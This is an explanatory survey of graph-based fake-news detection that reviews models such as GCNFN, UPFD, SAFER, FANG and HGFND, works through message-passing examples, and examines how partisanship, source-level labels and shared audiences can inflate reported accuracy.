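The most direct way to use a co-sharing graph is to average the scores of a domain's neighbours. When Keßler and colleagues tried this, it was right 38% of the time, barely better than the 36% they got from random guesses. The network helped only when combined with information about the domains themselves, and the gain depended on the model. With article text, GraphSAGE scored 8 points higher than the classifier without the network, and the other two graph neural networks scored 2 points higher.

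## Training graph neural networks on users and articles

Keßler and colleagues applied graph neural networks to news domains, and researchers have trained such networks on sharing data since at least 2019. These networks can combine the sharing record with the wording of articles, the sharers' own posts and the accounts they follow, while the factorisation in CSI uses only the sharing record.

### Message passing

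Every node, whether a user or an article, starts with a list of numbers that describes it. In one round of message passing, each node averages its neighbours' lists and combines the average with its own list. A common form of the update is:

h′ = f(W₁h + W₂m)

Here h is the node's current list, m is the average of its neighbours' lists, and f is a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with 0. All nodes use the same two matrices, W₁ and W₂. Training adjusts these matrices until the articles' final numbers predict the known verdicts.

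We can work through a small version of the six-user example by hand. We link each user to the articles they shared, use a single number for each list, set both weights to ½ and leave out f. Each article's number rates how sensational its wording is, from 0 to 1. Every user starts at 0.5 because the model has no information about users yet.

| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
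| Article A | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Article B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Article C | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Article D | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Article E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Article F | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| User 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| User 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

User 4 shared C, D and F, whose numbers average 0.7, so user 4's number rises to (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6 in the first round. Article F stays at 0.5 because all its sharers started at 0.5. In the second round, F's sharers have 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, which moves F up to 0.52. User 2 moves E down to 0.45. Information about an article reaches its sharers in the first round and the other articles they shared in the second.

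Like a graph neural network, the harmonic algorithm connects articles through the users who share them, but it spreads labels such as "real" or "fake" along those links. A graph neural network instead combines the features of linked users and articles, and training on the labels teaches it how to interpret those features.

More rounds would reach more distant articles, but each round makes the nodes more alike. The gap between A and D shrinks from 0.60 to 0.30 and then to 0.28. With enough rounds, every node would end up at 0.5, a problem called over-smoothing, so many models stop after two rounds.

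### Five designs from 2019 to 2022

Monti, Frasca and colleagues (2019) applied message passing to tweets in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning*. Their model is known in later papers as GCNFN. In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues introduced FANG, and Chandra, Mishra and colleagues presented SAFER in *Graph-based Modeling of Online Communities for Fake News Detection*. *User Preference-aware Fake News Detection* introduced UPFD in 2021, and Jeong, Ding and colleagues (2022) presented HGFND in *Nothing Stands Alone*.

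| Model | Nodes | Links | Source of the user representation | Do common sharers connect articles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNFN | Tweets about one article | Follows and reposts | Profile, activity and the tweet's words | No |
| UPFD | One article and its sharers | Reposts | The user's latest 200 tweets | No |
| SAFER | Users and articles | Shares and follows | Words of the articles the user shared | Yes |
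| FANG | Users, articles and outlets | Follows, engagements, publication, citations between outlets | Profile description | Yes |
| HGFND | Articles | One per user, joining everything that user shared | Average of the articles the user shared | Yes |

Papers often group all of these under "social context", but GCNFN and UPFD process each article's spread separately. GNN-CL, BiGCN, TGNF and GTN, which Jeong and colleagues used for comparison, do the same, so high scores for these six models are not evidence that co-sharing helps in judging news.

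### Models of a single article's spread

GCNFN builds a separate graph of tweets for each web address. It links two tweets if one author follows the other or if the story probably passed between them. Monti and colleagues matched 1,129 addresses to verdicts from fact-checkers and collected posts about them from 202,375 Twitter users. About 17% of the addresses carried false stories. They split the addresses at random five times, using about 60% for training, and reached an average AUC of 0.927 with the first 24 hours of posts and 0.90 with the first two hours.

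They then removed groups of inputs and found that user profiles and "network and spreading" mattered most. These two groups alone gave an AUC of nearly 0.90. But the second group contains follower counts, posting times and numbers of replies as well as the links, so the test doesn't show how much the links themselves contributed.

A harder version of the task gave the model only one tweet and its reposts. In this version, removing the tweets' text raised the AUC by 4 points. Fifteen URLs accounted for a fifth of the examples, and tweets sharing the same URL use similar words, so the model had probably learned the wording of a few big stories.

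UPFD represents each sharer with 768 numbers, which the language model BERT computes from their latest 200 tweets, nearly 20 million tweets in total. When an account no longer existed, the researchers substituted random tweets by other people who had shared the same article, which makes an article's sharers look more alike than they were. They also collected the tweets well after the articles had spread, so many of the tweets were probably written after the user shared the article.

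They used 314 political and 5,464 celebrity articles from FakeNewsNet, half of them false, with 20% for training, 10% for tuning and 70% for testing:

| Accuracy | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Article text only (better of two simple models) | 0.765 | 0.858 |
| GCNFN | 0.832 | 0.964 |
| UPFD | 0.846 | 0.972 |

UPFD's lead over GCNFN on the political articles amounts to about three of the 220 test articles. The same comparison lists CSI at 0.760 and 0.752, but the researchers ran only a part of CSI that reads the article's text, so those figures don't measure its suspiciousness scores.

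Removing every link from a variant of UPFD lowered its accuracy from 0.856 to 0.816 on political news and from 0.955 to 0.939 on celebrity news. Karn and Jensen (2025) found in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News* that more than three-quarters of the nodes in the repost trees are one step from the article, so the trees have little structure for a model to learn from.

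These models may still pick up some information about co-sharing. A person who shared two articles appears in two of UPFD's trees, represented by the same 768 numbers in each. If one tree is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network could recognise a regular sharer of false stories even with no link between the articles. None of the reported ablations tests for this.

### Users and articles in one graph

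SAFER explicitly connects users and training articles by putting them in one graph. To judge a new article, it averages the final vectors of the users who shared it. It then appends a vector that the language model RoBERTa produced from the article's text, and passes the combined vector to a logistic regression. CSI's Integrate module has the same structure, except that it averages one score per user instead of a vector.

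Chandra and colleagues tested SAFER on 20,350 GossipCop articles, 23% of them false, and on HealthStory, a set of 1,611 medical news stories that the website Health News Review had rated on ten criteria. The 28% of HealthStory articles that scored below 3 out of 5 counted as false. The researchers used 70% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing.

| F1 for false articles | GossipCop | HealthStory |
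|---|---|---|
| Text only (RoBERTa) | 0.686 | 0.575 |
| Majority rule | 0.772 | 0.082 |
| Graph without article text (best version) | 0.897 | 0.469 |
| SAFER (best version) | 0.947 | 0.625 |

The majority rule labels an article false if its sharers have, on average, shared more false articles than true ones. It does fairly well on celebrity news but fails almost completely on health news. On health news, the graph without text does hardly better than a program that flags every article, which would get an F1 of 0.44 on HealthStory.

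The audiences explain much of this difference. In the celebrity data, 38% of the users in the graph had shared only false articles, against 10% in the health data. Of the health users, 74% had shared both true and false articles, and they favoured one kind much less strongly than the celebrity users did. Message passing can't separate articles by audience when the audiences are largely the same. SAFER's modest gain on HealthStory shows that the graph can still add some information, but most of the accuracy there comes from the text.

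The celebrity result has a weakness of its own. Chandra and colleagues worried that the network might learn to identify a few very active accounts, each with its usual kind of article, and use them as a shortcut. They had already excluded users who shared more than 30% of the articles in either class. They then lowered the limit:

| Users removed from the GossipCop graph | F1 of SAFER (relational GCN version) |
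|---|---|
| Those above 30% of a class | 0.947 |
| Those above 10% | 0.819 |
| Those above 5% | 0.772 |
| Those above 1% | 0.659 |

To exceed the 10% limit, an account must have shared about 470 false articles or 1,570 true ones. Few accounts can have shared that many, yet removing them lowered the score by almost 13 points. An account that reposts everything from E! Online, the site that supplied true stories for this collection, would be an excellent predictor of true stories in this collection but useless in others. With the 1% limit, this version scored below RoBERTa alone, even though it still used RoBERTa's representation of the text. Two versions that use hyperbolic geometry did better, scoring about 0.72.

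Occasional sharers also hurt performance. On HealthStory, results improved as the researchers dropped the least active users, until they had dropped too many. They attribute the harm from occasional sharers to over-squashing, in which information from a very large number of neighbours has to fit into one short vector. They kept only the 20,000 most active users for health news and 30,000 for celebrity news, so the model doesn't use the shares of most users.

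### Adding outlets and stances

FANG treats an engagement differently depending on the user's attitude. Nguyen and colleagues sorted posts into neutral support, negative support (such as an outraged repost), denial and plain repetition of the headline. To tell support from denial, they trained a classifier on 2,527 labelled pairs of texts from 31 news events, and it was right 89% of the time. They acknowledge that any mistakes it makes pass into the graph.

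The model trains on three objectives at once. The first is to give similar vectors to users who follow each other, to outlets that cite each other, and to an outlet and its articles. The second is to predict a user's stance towards an article from the vectors of both. The third is to predict the verdicts. Articles with many sharers in common affect each other mainly through the stance objective, because the model has to fit the same users to all the articles they posted about. An LSTM also reads the vectors of each article's sharers in the order they posted, as CSI's Capture module does hour by hour.

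The data consists of 1,054 articles, 54,461 users and 442 outlets. With 90% of the articles for training, removing parts of the model gave these results:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| CSI without posting times | 0.668 |
| A plain graph network without posting times | 0.706 |
| FANG without posting times | 0.718 |
| FANG without the stance objective | 0.741 |
| FANG | 0.752 |

The stance objective adds only 0.011 here, but 0.033 when the model trains on 30% of the articles. It lets the network learn from every post, including posts about unlabelled articles, which matters more when few articles are labelled.

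The comparison with CSI is the closest measure of how much message passing improves on factorisation, since both models had the same articles and posts. FANG's AUC is higher by 0.05 without posting times and by 0.06 with them. This difference combines the effects of follower links, stances, citations and the network itself. With about 105 articles left for testing, an AUC has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference is no larger than the uncertainty.

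### One link for each user

An article graph breaks a user's history into pairs. User 4 in the example shared C, D and F, which produces the links C–D, C–F and D–F. Three users who each shared a different one of those pairs would produce the same links. A hypergraph preserves this difference by allowing one link to join any number of nodes, so user 4 becomes a single link containing C, D and F. The incidence matrix, with its rows and columns swapped, defines these links.

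Each layer of HGFND first uses the articles in each link to calculate a vector for that link, then uses each article's links to calculate a new vector for that article. With plain averages and the same starting numbers as before, user 4's link gets 0.7 and user 5's gets 0.5, so F moves from 0.5 to 0.6. User 6 shared only one article, so forms no link. HGFND actually uses attention instead of plain averages, meaning that it learns the weights and can give less weight to an uninformative user or article.

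Jeong and colleagues used the UPFD data and its split, and gave each article a starting vector based on its text and repost tree. Besides the user links, they connected articles that people had posted about on the same day or in the same hour, and articles that mention the same names.

A hypergraph also limits how many links prolific sharers add. The most active account had shared 2,426 of the 5,464 celebrity articles, which would create 2.9 million links in an article graph but only one in a hypergraph. Wu and Hooi's DECOR instead keeps the links between pairs of articles and corrects their weights.

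| Accuracy | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| UPFD (no links between articles) | 0.804 | 0.964 |
| HGFND, links by time and names only | 0.852 | 0.900 |
| HGFND, user links only | 0.872 | 0.973 |
| HGFND, all links | 0.911 | 0.975 |

Jeong and colleagues ran UPFD themselves and got slightly lower figures than the original ones. UPFD is the natural comparison because it uses the same text, user histories and repost trees. Adding only the user links raises accuracy by 6.8 points on political news and 0.9 points on celebrity news.

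In the researchers' ablation, removing the user links from the full model lowered accuracy on celebrity news by 7.5 points, to 0.900. This drop overstates the value of co-sharing. UPFD, which connects no articles, scores well above 0.900, so linking articles only by time and name must reduce accuracy, and that reduction accounts for most of the 7.5 points.

The political result also calls for caution, because linking articles only by the day people posted about them gave an accuracy of 0.836, higher than that of any competing model. Shared dates shouldn't be that informative about truth in general. Perhaps the true and false articles in this small collection cluster in different weeks, in which case the user links may also partly reflect timing.

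To show the value of hypergraphs, Jeong and colleagues converted their hypergraph into an ordinary article graph and ran three standard networks on it. The best network reached 0.808 on politics and 0.948 on celebrities. However, they gave these networks only the articles' text, without the repost trees, so the 10-point gap on politics between the best network and the hypergraph model isn't due to the hypergraph alone.

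HGFND's most striking result is its accuracy with few labels. With 2.5% of the celebrity training labels, or about 27 articles, it was still 96.5% accurate, while UPFD fell to 87.8%. Jeong and colleagues removed the other training articles from the hypergraph but kept the test articles in it, so a verdict on one article could still influence test articles through users who shared both, much as in the harmonic algorithm. As with the Facebook pages, such a result can also arise when the true and false items come from sources with separate audiences.

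### What the extra information costs

A factorised user graph needs only a list of who shared what, but the graph models also need profiles, follower lists or posting histories. Nguyen and colleagues warn that such datasets go out of date quickly as posts and links vanish. By 2022, so many accounts in FakeNewsNet had become inaccessible that Jeong and colleagues relied on the numbers stored with UPFD.

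The memory a model needs depends on its design. HGAT, an earlier model with a node for every user and article, ran out of memory processing the celebrity data on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. HGFND, Jeong and colleagues' method, ran on the same card because it keeps only people who shared more than one article. But HGFND needs the test articles in the hypergraph during training, so it has no ready way to judge articles published later.

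FANG handles new users and articles better because it learns a rule for calculating a node's numbers from the node's own description and its neighbours. When a new user or article arrives, the model applies the rule only to that part of the graph, whereas an SVD has to use the whole table. SAFER can also classify a new article without retraining if people already in its graph have shared it.

Estimates become harder to explain than with an article graph, whose links an editor can look up. In HGFND's celebrity data, the average article belongs to 38 user links, each containing 13 articles on average, so hundreds of articles can influence a single estimate after one layer.

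Attention weights offer a partial remedy, because they show which posts counted most. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, FANG correctly classified a story as false and gave the most weight to a denial by a user with no profile description. That user had correctly denied another false story before and had followers with credible profiles. An editor could check these details. But the weights don't show how the prediction would have changed without that post, and the researchers chose the example themselves.

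### Language models and simulated readers

In *Bridging Thoughts and Words*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) argue that graphs spanning many articles need plenty of shares, which a new story doesn't have, and often use links between articles that wouldn't exist yet at the time of detection. Their own model instead uses the text, building a graph of the sentences and names within one article.

Kuntur, Krzywda and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection*, also leave users out of their graph. They link each text to the two or five others with the most similar wording. On FakeNewsNet, their best graph network reached an F1 of 0.791 and took about 8 milliseconds to run. An ordinary neural network given the same word counts reached 0.664, but its score varied by 29 points between runs, compared with less than 2 for the graph network. Failed runs of the ordinary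 network may therefore account for much of the gap.

Large language models can read how an article spread, but the full record of reposts and comments is too much for them to handle. MAGER, the system in *Reasoning through Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), therefore searches for short patterns to show the model, such as an article, a suspicious user and the kind of reply that user got. It starts with a set of patterns, alters or recombines the best ones, and keeps a new pattern if it leads to more correct verdicts and better reasoning on labelled articles. The language model needs no training. Zhou and colleagues report that MAGER outperforms existing methods on three datasets when labels are scarce. Like GCNFN, it builds a separate graph for each article, so it does not use co-sharing.

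*Ahead of the Spread* (2026) uses software agents to simulate how an article would spread before real people have shared it. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use real users in *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains*, and their design is the closest of the recent ones to co-sharing. They aim to judge news on a new subject, such as a sudden epidemic, before anyone has verdicts on it, by connecting it to older subjects through people who have shared news on both.

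For each user, a language model writes a self-description covering what type of user they are and what news they like and dislike. It then predicts from that description whether the user would repost a given article. If it predicts "ignore" for an article the user reposted, it revises the description, and it repeats this until its predictions match the user's history. Next, it picks articles similar to those the user shared, predicts which ones the user would also have shared, and writes the comments. Yang and colleagues add these simulated engagements to the real ones, train on two subjects and test on a third. They report better results than earlier methods on three datasets.

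The self-description could help with debunkers, because it treats them as a separate type of user. It is harder to check whether the descriptions are accurate, because users don't necessarily reject the articles they don't share. A description that always predicts a repost would never need the correction for missed reposts.

The simulated shares also differ from real ones as evidence. In the six-user example, user 6 had shared only F. If the language model predicts that user 6 would also have shared C, the graph gains a link between F and a false article. That link comes from the similarity of the two texts and the model's representation of user 6. Such links may help a classifier that has little other data, but they add no new observations of what readers chose to share.

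## Checking whether a shared audience reflects falsehood or politics

The methods described so far range from one weight per user to graph neural networks, but their predictions all depend on some groups of users sharing more false news than others.

Some evidence suggests that groups differ in this way. *Decoding the News Media Diet of Disinformation Spreaders* compares the kinds of sites people share with what they would share by chance, given the size of each category. People who shared fake news or hoaxes tended to alternate them with conspiracy theories and junk science. The links between mainstream media and science, the more reliable categories, were weaker.

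Such predictions can also succeed for reasons unrelated to truth. The people in a group may share a political side, an interest in a topic, a language or a favourite singer. If most of the false articles in a dataset appeal to that group, a model can score well just by recognising the group. Suppose a researcher collects hoaxes from Italian pages and true stories from Finnish ones. A model could use the sharers to predict the labels almost perfectly, but it would classify every true Italian story as a hoax.

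Fandom has a similar effect. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe et al., 2025) gives the example of Taylor Swift fans, who share stories about her from many outlets, including the sports network ESPN. If gossip sites published a run of false stories about her, many of the people who shared them would also share ESPN's accurate ones.

### A good score from politics alone

Politics is harder to rule out than language, because unreliable outlets in a dataset may mostly lean one way. In Samory and colleagues' network, every rated source in the group of fake and right-wing sites leaned right. An invented collection of 1,000 articles shows how much a model could gain from this:

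| | Mostly right-leaning sharers | Mostly left-leaning sharers |
|---|---|---|
| False articles | 300 | 100 |
| True articles | 200 | 400 |

A model that detects only the sharers' political side and flags every article in the right-leaning column as false is 70% accurate. Its recall is 75% and its AUC is 0.71, slightly above the 0.691 that CSI reached in Nguyen and colleagues' test. Yet it flags all 200 true articles with right-leaning sharers and misses all 100 false articles with left-leaning sharers. Its AUC within either column is 0.5, the same as guessing.

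Even a model that ignores who the sharers are might detect their politics. *Topology comparison of Twitter diffusion networks effectively reveals misleading information* cites research in which the networks of left-leaning and right-leaning Twitter users differed in shape, for example in the average number of links per user and in how tightly the links clustered. Those were networks of follows, reposts and mentions, so the differences may not carry over to the spread of a single article.

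### How divided news sharing is

How much a model can gain from politics depends on how politically divided audiences are. Researchers disagree about how divided they are, partly because they measure different things.

The largest of the studies discussed here covers Reddit, a platform made up of thousands of forums. Mok, Inzlicht and Anderson (2023), in *Echo Tunnels*, collected 8.5 million posts linking to news articles, up to June 2021. They took each outlet's political leaning from AllSides, which rates outlets from −2 (left) to +2 (right).

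A method similar to co-sharing places 10,000 forums on a political scale. It counts two forums as similar if many of the same people comment in both. A forum's score is its distance from the average forum, in standard deviations, along a line running from r/progressive to r/Conservative. r/Conservative scores 5.82, r/democrats scores −4.67 and r/ukulele is close to 0.

An outlet's AllSides rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the average score of the forums where people posted its articles, which makes Reddit look extremely divided. But when Mok and colleagues compared forums instead, a forum's score had a correlation of only 0.36 with the average rating of the outlets posted there.

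A few forums account for much of the gap. The researchers identified 50 openly partisan forums, which contain 10.4% of the posts. Among these, the correlation was 0.86, and every right-leaning outlet had an average score above 4. In the other forums, all but four outlets were within one standard deviation of the average, and the furthest was 1.25 standard deviations away. An outlet with 10% of its posts in forums scoring 5 and the rest in forums scoring 0 would average 0.5, so a small share of posts in partisan forums is enough to rank outlets by their politics.

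This suggests that co-sharing methods will find clear political groups among a minority of committed sharers and only faint ones elsewhere. Many of these methods rely on regular sharers, who may well be more partisan than the average user. The Reddit study can't be used to confirm this, because it measured where people posted articles, not how divided each person's posting history was.

The division also changes over time. Until December 2015, the middle half of the outlets spanned no more than one standard deviation on the political scale. The span peaked at 2.44 standard deviations in February 2017 and was below 1.5 after May 2019. Sharing data from around the 2016 US election may therefore show unusually divided audiences, and a model tested on that data may look better than it would on news from a less divided year.

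A forum's audience may stay together after the forum is restricted. In February 2020, Reddit restricted r/The_Donald, which had hosted about a third of all links to far-right outlets since 2016. Right-wing news on the platform fell by 30% within a month. By May, the share of far-right news that appeared in r/Conservative had risen from 15% to 39%, and far-right outlets were back in strongly partisan forums. Mok and colleagues think the sharing moved, though they call this speculative.

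Research on what people read has generally found milder divisions. Green and colleagues summarise studies that found fairly low partisan segregation in online news consumption, and that Facebook users often saw politically distant sources through friends with different views. Later research that included Facebook Pages and Groups, which people often follow because of their politics, found more segregation. The Facebook posts that Tacchini and colleagues used all came from Pages, which may help explain why so few users in their data liked both hoaxes and non-hoaxes.

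### One outlet, several audiences

Much of the evidence for mixed audiences comes from data on outlets rather than individual articles. An outlet can look moderate because people on both sides share the same articles, or because each side shares different ones.

Green and colleagues compared the two levels using Twitter accounts matched to US voter records. Their data contain 369,675 political articles from 718 sites, shared in 2017 and 2018. They estimated how likely each user was to be a Democrat, converted that probability to a score from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican), and gave each article the average score of the users who shared it.

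*The Wall Street Journal* scored −0.34, close to the average of −0.39 for all the Twitter data. But its most Republican articles were largely conservative opinion pieces, while its most Democratic ones were news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans, so the outlet's middling score described neither group. The researchers found the same kind of split in what people shared and saw on Facebook.

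Germany has more than two main parties, so a single left–right scale misses some of the divisions. In *A political cartography of news sharing*, Gaisbauer, Pournaki and Ohme (2025) started with a table of 1.2 million Twitter users and the 433 members of parliament they followed. They separated it into patterns with a method based on SVD, the operation that CSI applies to its user graph. The second strongest pattern mostly reflected how many followers a politician had, so they left it out. Co-sharing models usually keep the strongest patterns without checking what they represent, so they may include a pattern like this one.

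The researchers kept two patterns, which correspond roughly to left versus right and to scepticism about elites, the EU and free trade. They then used more than 500,000 tweets to map the people who shared articles from 26 German outlets in March 2023. They could place the users behind about 60% of the shares.

The news magazine *Focus* had readers in several political camps, but few of its articles reached more than one. Users in the centre or to its left shared a story about low water in the Rhine. A report criticising the economy minister's heating law circulated mostly on the right, especially among users sceptical of elites and the EU. But people near the left-wing party Die Linke and people near the right-wing populist AfD shared the same articles from the alternative site *NachDenkSeiten*, so people who share the same news aren't always close together on the left–right scale.

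Topic and politics are also hard to separate. People across the political spectrum shared news about climate and the environment, but different camps shared different kinds of stories. Stories about extreme weather circulated mostly among users left of centre, while the users most sceptical of elites and the EU focused on stories about climate science and its institutions.

These results support using an article graph rather than an outlet graph, because two articles from the same outlet may have almost no sharers in common. They also mean that links between articles can reflect politics more strongly than links between outlets do, so a researcher who switches to articles for a sharper signal may also pick up more politics.

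### Mainstream articles that circulate with fake news

Goel and colleagues used the article graph to study which mainstream articles circulate among people who share fake news, and whether those articles differ from others by the same outlets.

The researchers began with 1.6 million Twitter accounts matched to US voter records, which helps exclude automated accounts. From May 2018 to November 2021, about 450,000 of these users shared about 420,000 articles that each had at least 20 sharers. About 24,000 of the articles came from 276 sites that, according to NewsGuard, regularly publish false content. The researchers counted all of these articles as fake news without checking them individually.

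They then linked fake articles to reliable ones. They scored each link by how many users had shared both articles, corrected for the popularity of each, much as in PMI.

A mainstream article counted as "co-shared" if at least one of its links to fake articles scored in the top 1%. It went into the control group if none of its links reached the top 5%. This produced about 91,000 co-shared articles and 51,000 controls from the same outlets.

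The 1% cut-off applies to links, not articles, which makes it looser than it sounds. A mainstream article can have links to thousands of fake ones, so nearly a quarter of the 395,000 mainstream articles qualified. Widely shared articles also have more links and therefore more chances to qualify, even though each score is adjusted for popularity.

To compare the two groups, the researchers used software that extracts short statements of who does what to whom. It works in three steps:

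1. It splits each text into sentences and finds the actor, the verb and whoever or whatever the action affects.
2. It merges different names for the same thing, such as "vaccine", "vaccination" and "flu vaccine". It leaves verbs alone, because similar-looking verbs can have opposite meanings.
3. It joins the parts into a label such as "vaccine cause shingles", which the researchers call a narrative.

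They ran it at two levels of detail, one with broad categories and one with specific ones. They then collected the narratives found in fake articles and in more than 20,000 claims that fact-checkers had rated false, and counted how often each appeared in the two groups of mainstream articles.

Co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 of these narratives, compared with 0.58 for the controls. These made up an average of 2.2% of all the narratives in a co-shared article and 1.3% in a control. The percentages vary widely between articles, with standard deviations of 4.2 and 3.3 percentage points, so the two groups overlap heavily. The difference is clear across tens of thousands of articles but would be little help in judging a single one.

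The researchers ran 18 tests, covering three sets of outlets, three lists of narratives and both levels of detail. In 17 of them, the narratives were significantly more common in co-shared articles. The effect sizes for all reliable outlets, where 0 means no difference, depend strongly on where the narratives came from:

| Source of the narratives | Broad | Specific |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles (most frequent 1%) | 0.63 | 0.75 |
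| Claims rated false by fact-checkers | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The researchers used the same fake articles in the first row to pick out the co-shared group. People tend to share several articles on a subject that interests them, so a fake and a mainstream article with the same sharers will often cover the same events and use the same phrases. The effect is much smaller for the fact-checked claims, which come from elsewhere and give a fairer test. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that interest in particular topics could explain part of the difference, and suggest repeating the tests within single topics.

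The narratives on these lists aren't necessarily false, either. One of the most frequent narratives found in misinformation and co-shared articles but not in the controls was "russian hack dnc", and Russian agents did hack the Democratic National Committee, according to the Mueller investigation. Also, because the software works one sentence at a time, an article that reports a false claim and corrects it in the next sentence still counts as containing the claim.

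### Testing for partisanship

The co-shared articles might just be the ones that appeal to conservatives. Articles with right-leaning audiences did contain more of the narratives, so Goel and colleagues adjusted for the audience's political leaning. In one version of the analysis, they also adjusted for the outlet, so they were comparing articles from the same outlet whose audiences had similar political leanings.

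After accounting for partisanship, co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing one of the narratives. If 40% of control articles contained one, about 45% of otherwise similar co-shared articles would. Repeating the original tests with liberal outlets alone also gave significant results in all six cases. Partisanship therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, but the remaining difference is modest.

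### Accurate reporting in support of false stories

The case studies show why people who share fake news might want a mainstream article. In the vaccine case study, Goel and colleagues looked at nine co-shared articles from liberal mainstream outlets that contained narratives about vaccinated people spreading disease. Three had headlines that left out important context. One of these headlines, in *The Hill*, was "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant", although the article reported that experts were encouraging vaccination to curb the spread. A similar article in *The Washington Post*, about an outbreak in Massachusetts, was the second most shared of that newspaper's 444 vaccine articles in the data among people who had shared fake news about vaccines.

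Two more of the nine were old reports that users had begun sharing again, including a 2017 story by the broadcaster NPR about polio cases caused by mutated vaccine strains. The remaining four were not obviously being used to mislead, so an article may also appear among fake news for an ordinary reason.

For voter fraud, they found 11 mainstream articles that could support the false claim that mail-in ballots would decide, or had decided, the 2020 US election. Six reported real or formally alleged cases of fraud, such as a West Virginia mail carrier who pleaded guilty. The cases were small, but users cited them as proof of widespread fraud. Two articles quoted a politician's fraud claim without challenging it.

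The other three were even easier to use in support of the conspiracy theory. One was a 2012 *New York Times* report headlined "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections". Another, in *The Washington Post*, described a plot to use mail-in ballots against Lincoln in 1864. It was the most shared of the *Post*'s 99 articles on the subject among people who had shared fake news about voter fraud. The third was an opinion piece against postal voting.

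Users share these stories partly because they come from a mainstream source. Some pointed out that even *The New York Times* had warned about mail-in ballots. Unreliable outlets also use mainstream news for their own purposes. *Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019), which traced copied content across 713,000 articles from 194 sources, found some outlets that mixed material from mainstream and conspiracy sites, and conspiracy sites that used a mainstream outlet's error as a reason to distrust the mainstream media.

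People may instead share a mainstream article to attack it. To check this, three annotators read 100 random tweets in which someone who had shared at least five fake articles linked to a trustworthy outlet. Only three tweets struck at least two of the annotators as criticizing the article, the outlet or that type of media. With a sample of 100, the true proportion could be as high as about 8%. It could be higher still if some critics posted only a link and expected their followers to recognize the irony, because the annotators could have answered that they needed more context instead of marking those tweets as critical.

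*Information Pathways and Voids in Critical German Online Communities*, a study of vaccine debates on Telegram and X, identified five purposes for sharing mainstream information. In one of them, users posted a link, sometimes with an excerpt, without adding a comment. A co-sharing model records posts of all five kinds as the same 1 in the incidence matrix.

A true article can therefore appear near false ones in the graph because the same people find it useful. Its position may be good evidence of how people are using it but little evidence that it is false. If a platform flagged every article with a top-1% link to fake news, it would flag 91,000 mainstream articles and at most 24,000 fake ones in Goel and colleagues' data, so about four in five flagged articles would be mainstream. A method that weighed all of an article's links would probably do better, but the same ambiguity would remain.

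The list of 91,000 articles would be more useful to an editor who wants to know which headlines are easily misused. The co-shared mainstream articles had about 121 sharers each on average, compared with 58 for fake articles, so they may do more to spread a misleading story.

### How source-level labels inflate results

Source-level labels hide this kind of misuse. *Behind the Paper*, an essay by the same researchers about their study, cites a *Chicago Tribune* headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a Covid vaccination. Someone who shares three fake articles and three mainstream ones like this, all to discourage vaccination, has equal numbers of "true" and "false" shares, so the harmonic algorithm would give that person a value of 0.

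The labels also make a method look more accurate than it is. Suppose a page publishes 100 posts, of which 90 are false and 10 are accurate, and a source-level label marks all 100 as hoaxes. Here is how two methods would score:

| | Accuracy against the page's label | Accuracy against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everything the page's regulars share | 100% | 90% |
| Flags only the 90 false posts | 90% | 100% |

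The evaluation ranks the worse method first. A model trained on these labels would also learn to ignore any difference between the accurate posts and the false ones, because the labels penalise distinguishing them.

Holding out whole pages, as Tacchini and colleagues did in one of their Facebook tests, stops a model from succeeding just by recognising each page's regular users. But if all the unreliable pages cover one subject and all the reliable ones another, a model can still classify a new page by the subject its audience likes.

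### Separating politics from falsehood

A quick first check is to give a simple classifier only the average political leaning of each article's sharers. In the invented collection of 1,000 articles, it would reach an AUC of about 0.71. A co-sharing model that scored 0.73 on the same articles would add little, but the same score would be a larger improvement in a collection where political leaning alone scored 0.5.

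Researchers can also calculate the AUC separately for articles with left-leaning and right-leaning audiences. If the model only distinguishes left from right, its AUC falls to 0.5 in both groups, but if it picks up signs of falsehood, its AUC stays above 0.5. Two groups may be too coarse, because a model could still score above 0.5 by distinguishing moderate conservatives from committed ones. Narrower bands of political leaning would help, as would a second political dimension in countries like Germany.

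Both checks require an estimate of each user's politics. Green and colleagues took theirs from a commercial voter file, which exists for the United States but not for most countries. Gaisbauer and colleagues based theirs on the politicians each user follows, a method that works in other countries but leaves out anyone who follows fewer than three. Estimating politics from the news people share would be circular, because the check would then use the same sharing data as the model.

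Comparing articles within one outlet controls for the outlet's reputation and much of its usual audience. Goel and colleagues used this design to compare narratives, and it would work for falsehood too if fact-checkers had judged individual articles instead of whole outlets. The outlet must also have published enough false and true articles, and these should cover similar topics. Otherwise the model may only learn that one part of the audience prefers opinion pieces and another prefers news reports, as with *The Wall Street Journal*.

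## Telling bots and organised promoters from ordinary sharers

Organisers can deliberately create the same overlap in a user graph that shared politics creates on its own. CSI's high scorers, who posted early and in bursts about false items, could have been software, paid promoters or keen readers. At least four kinds of account can look suspicious in such a graph:

| Kind of account | Why it looks suspicious | What could help identify it |
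|---|---|---|
| Automated account (bot) | Shares far more than most people do | Posting rhythm, profile details, traces of posting software |
| Coordinated accounts run by people | Share nearly the same items as one another | Repeated near-simultaneous posts, similar histories |
| Very active sincere sharer | Shares many items, including false ones | A known owner, an ordinary daily routine |
| News account or critic | Posts one outlet's whole output, or many false stories in order to rebut them | The text of the posts, a stated affiliation |

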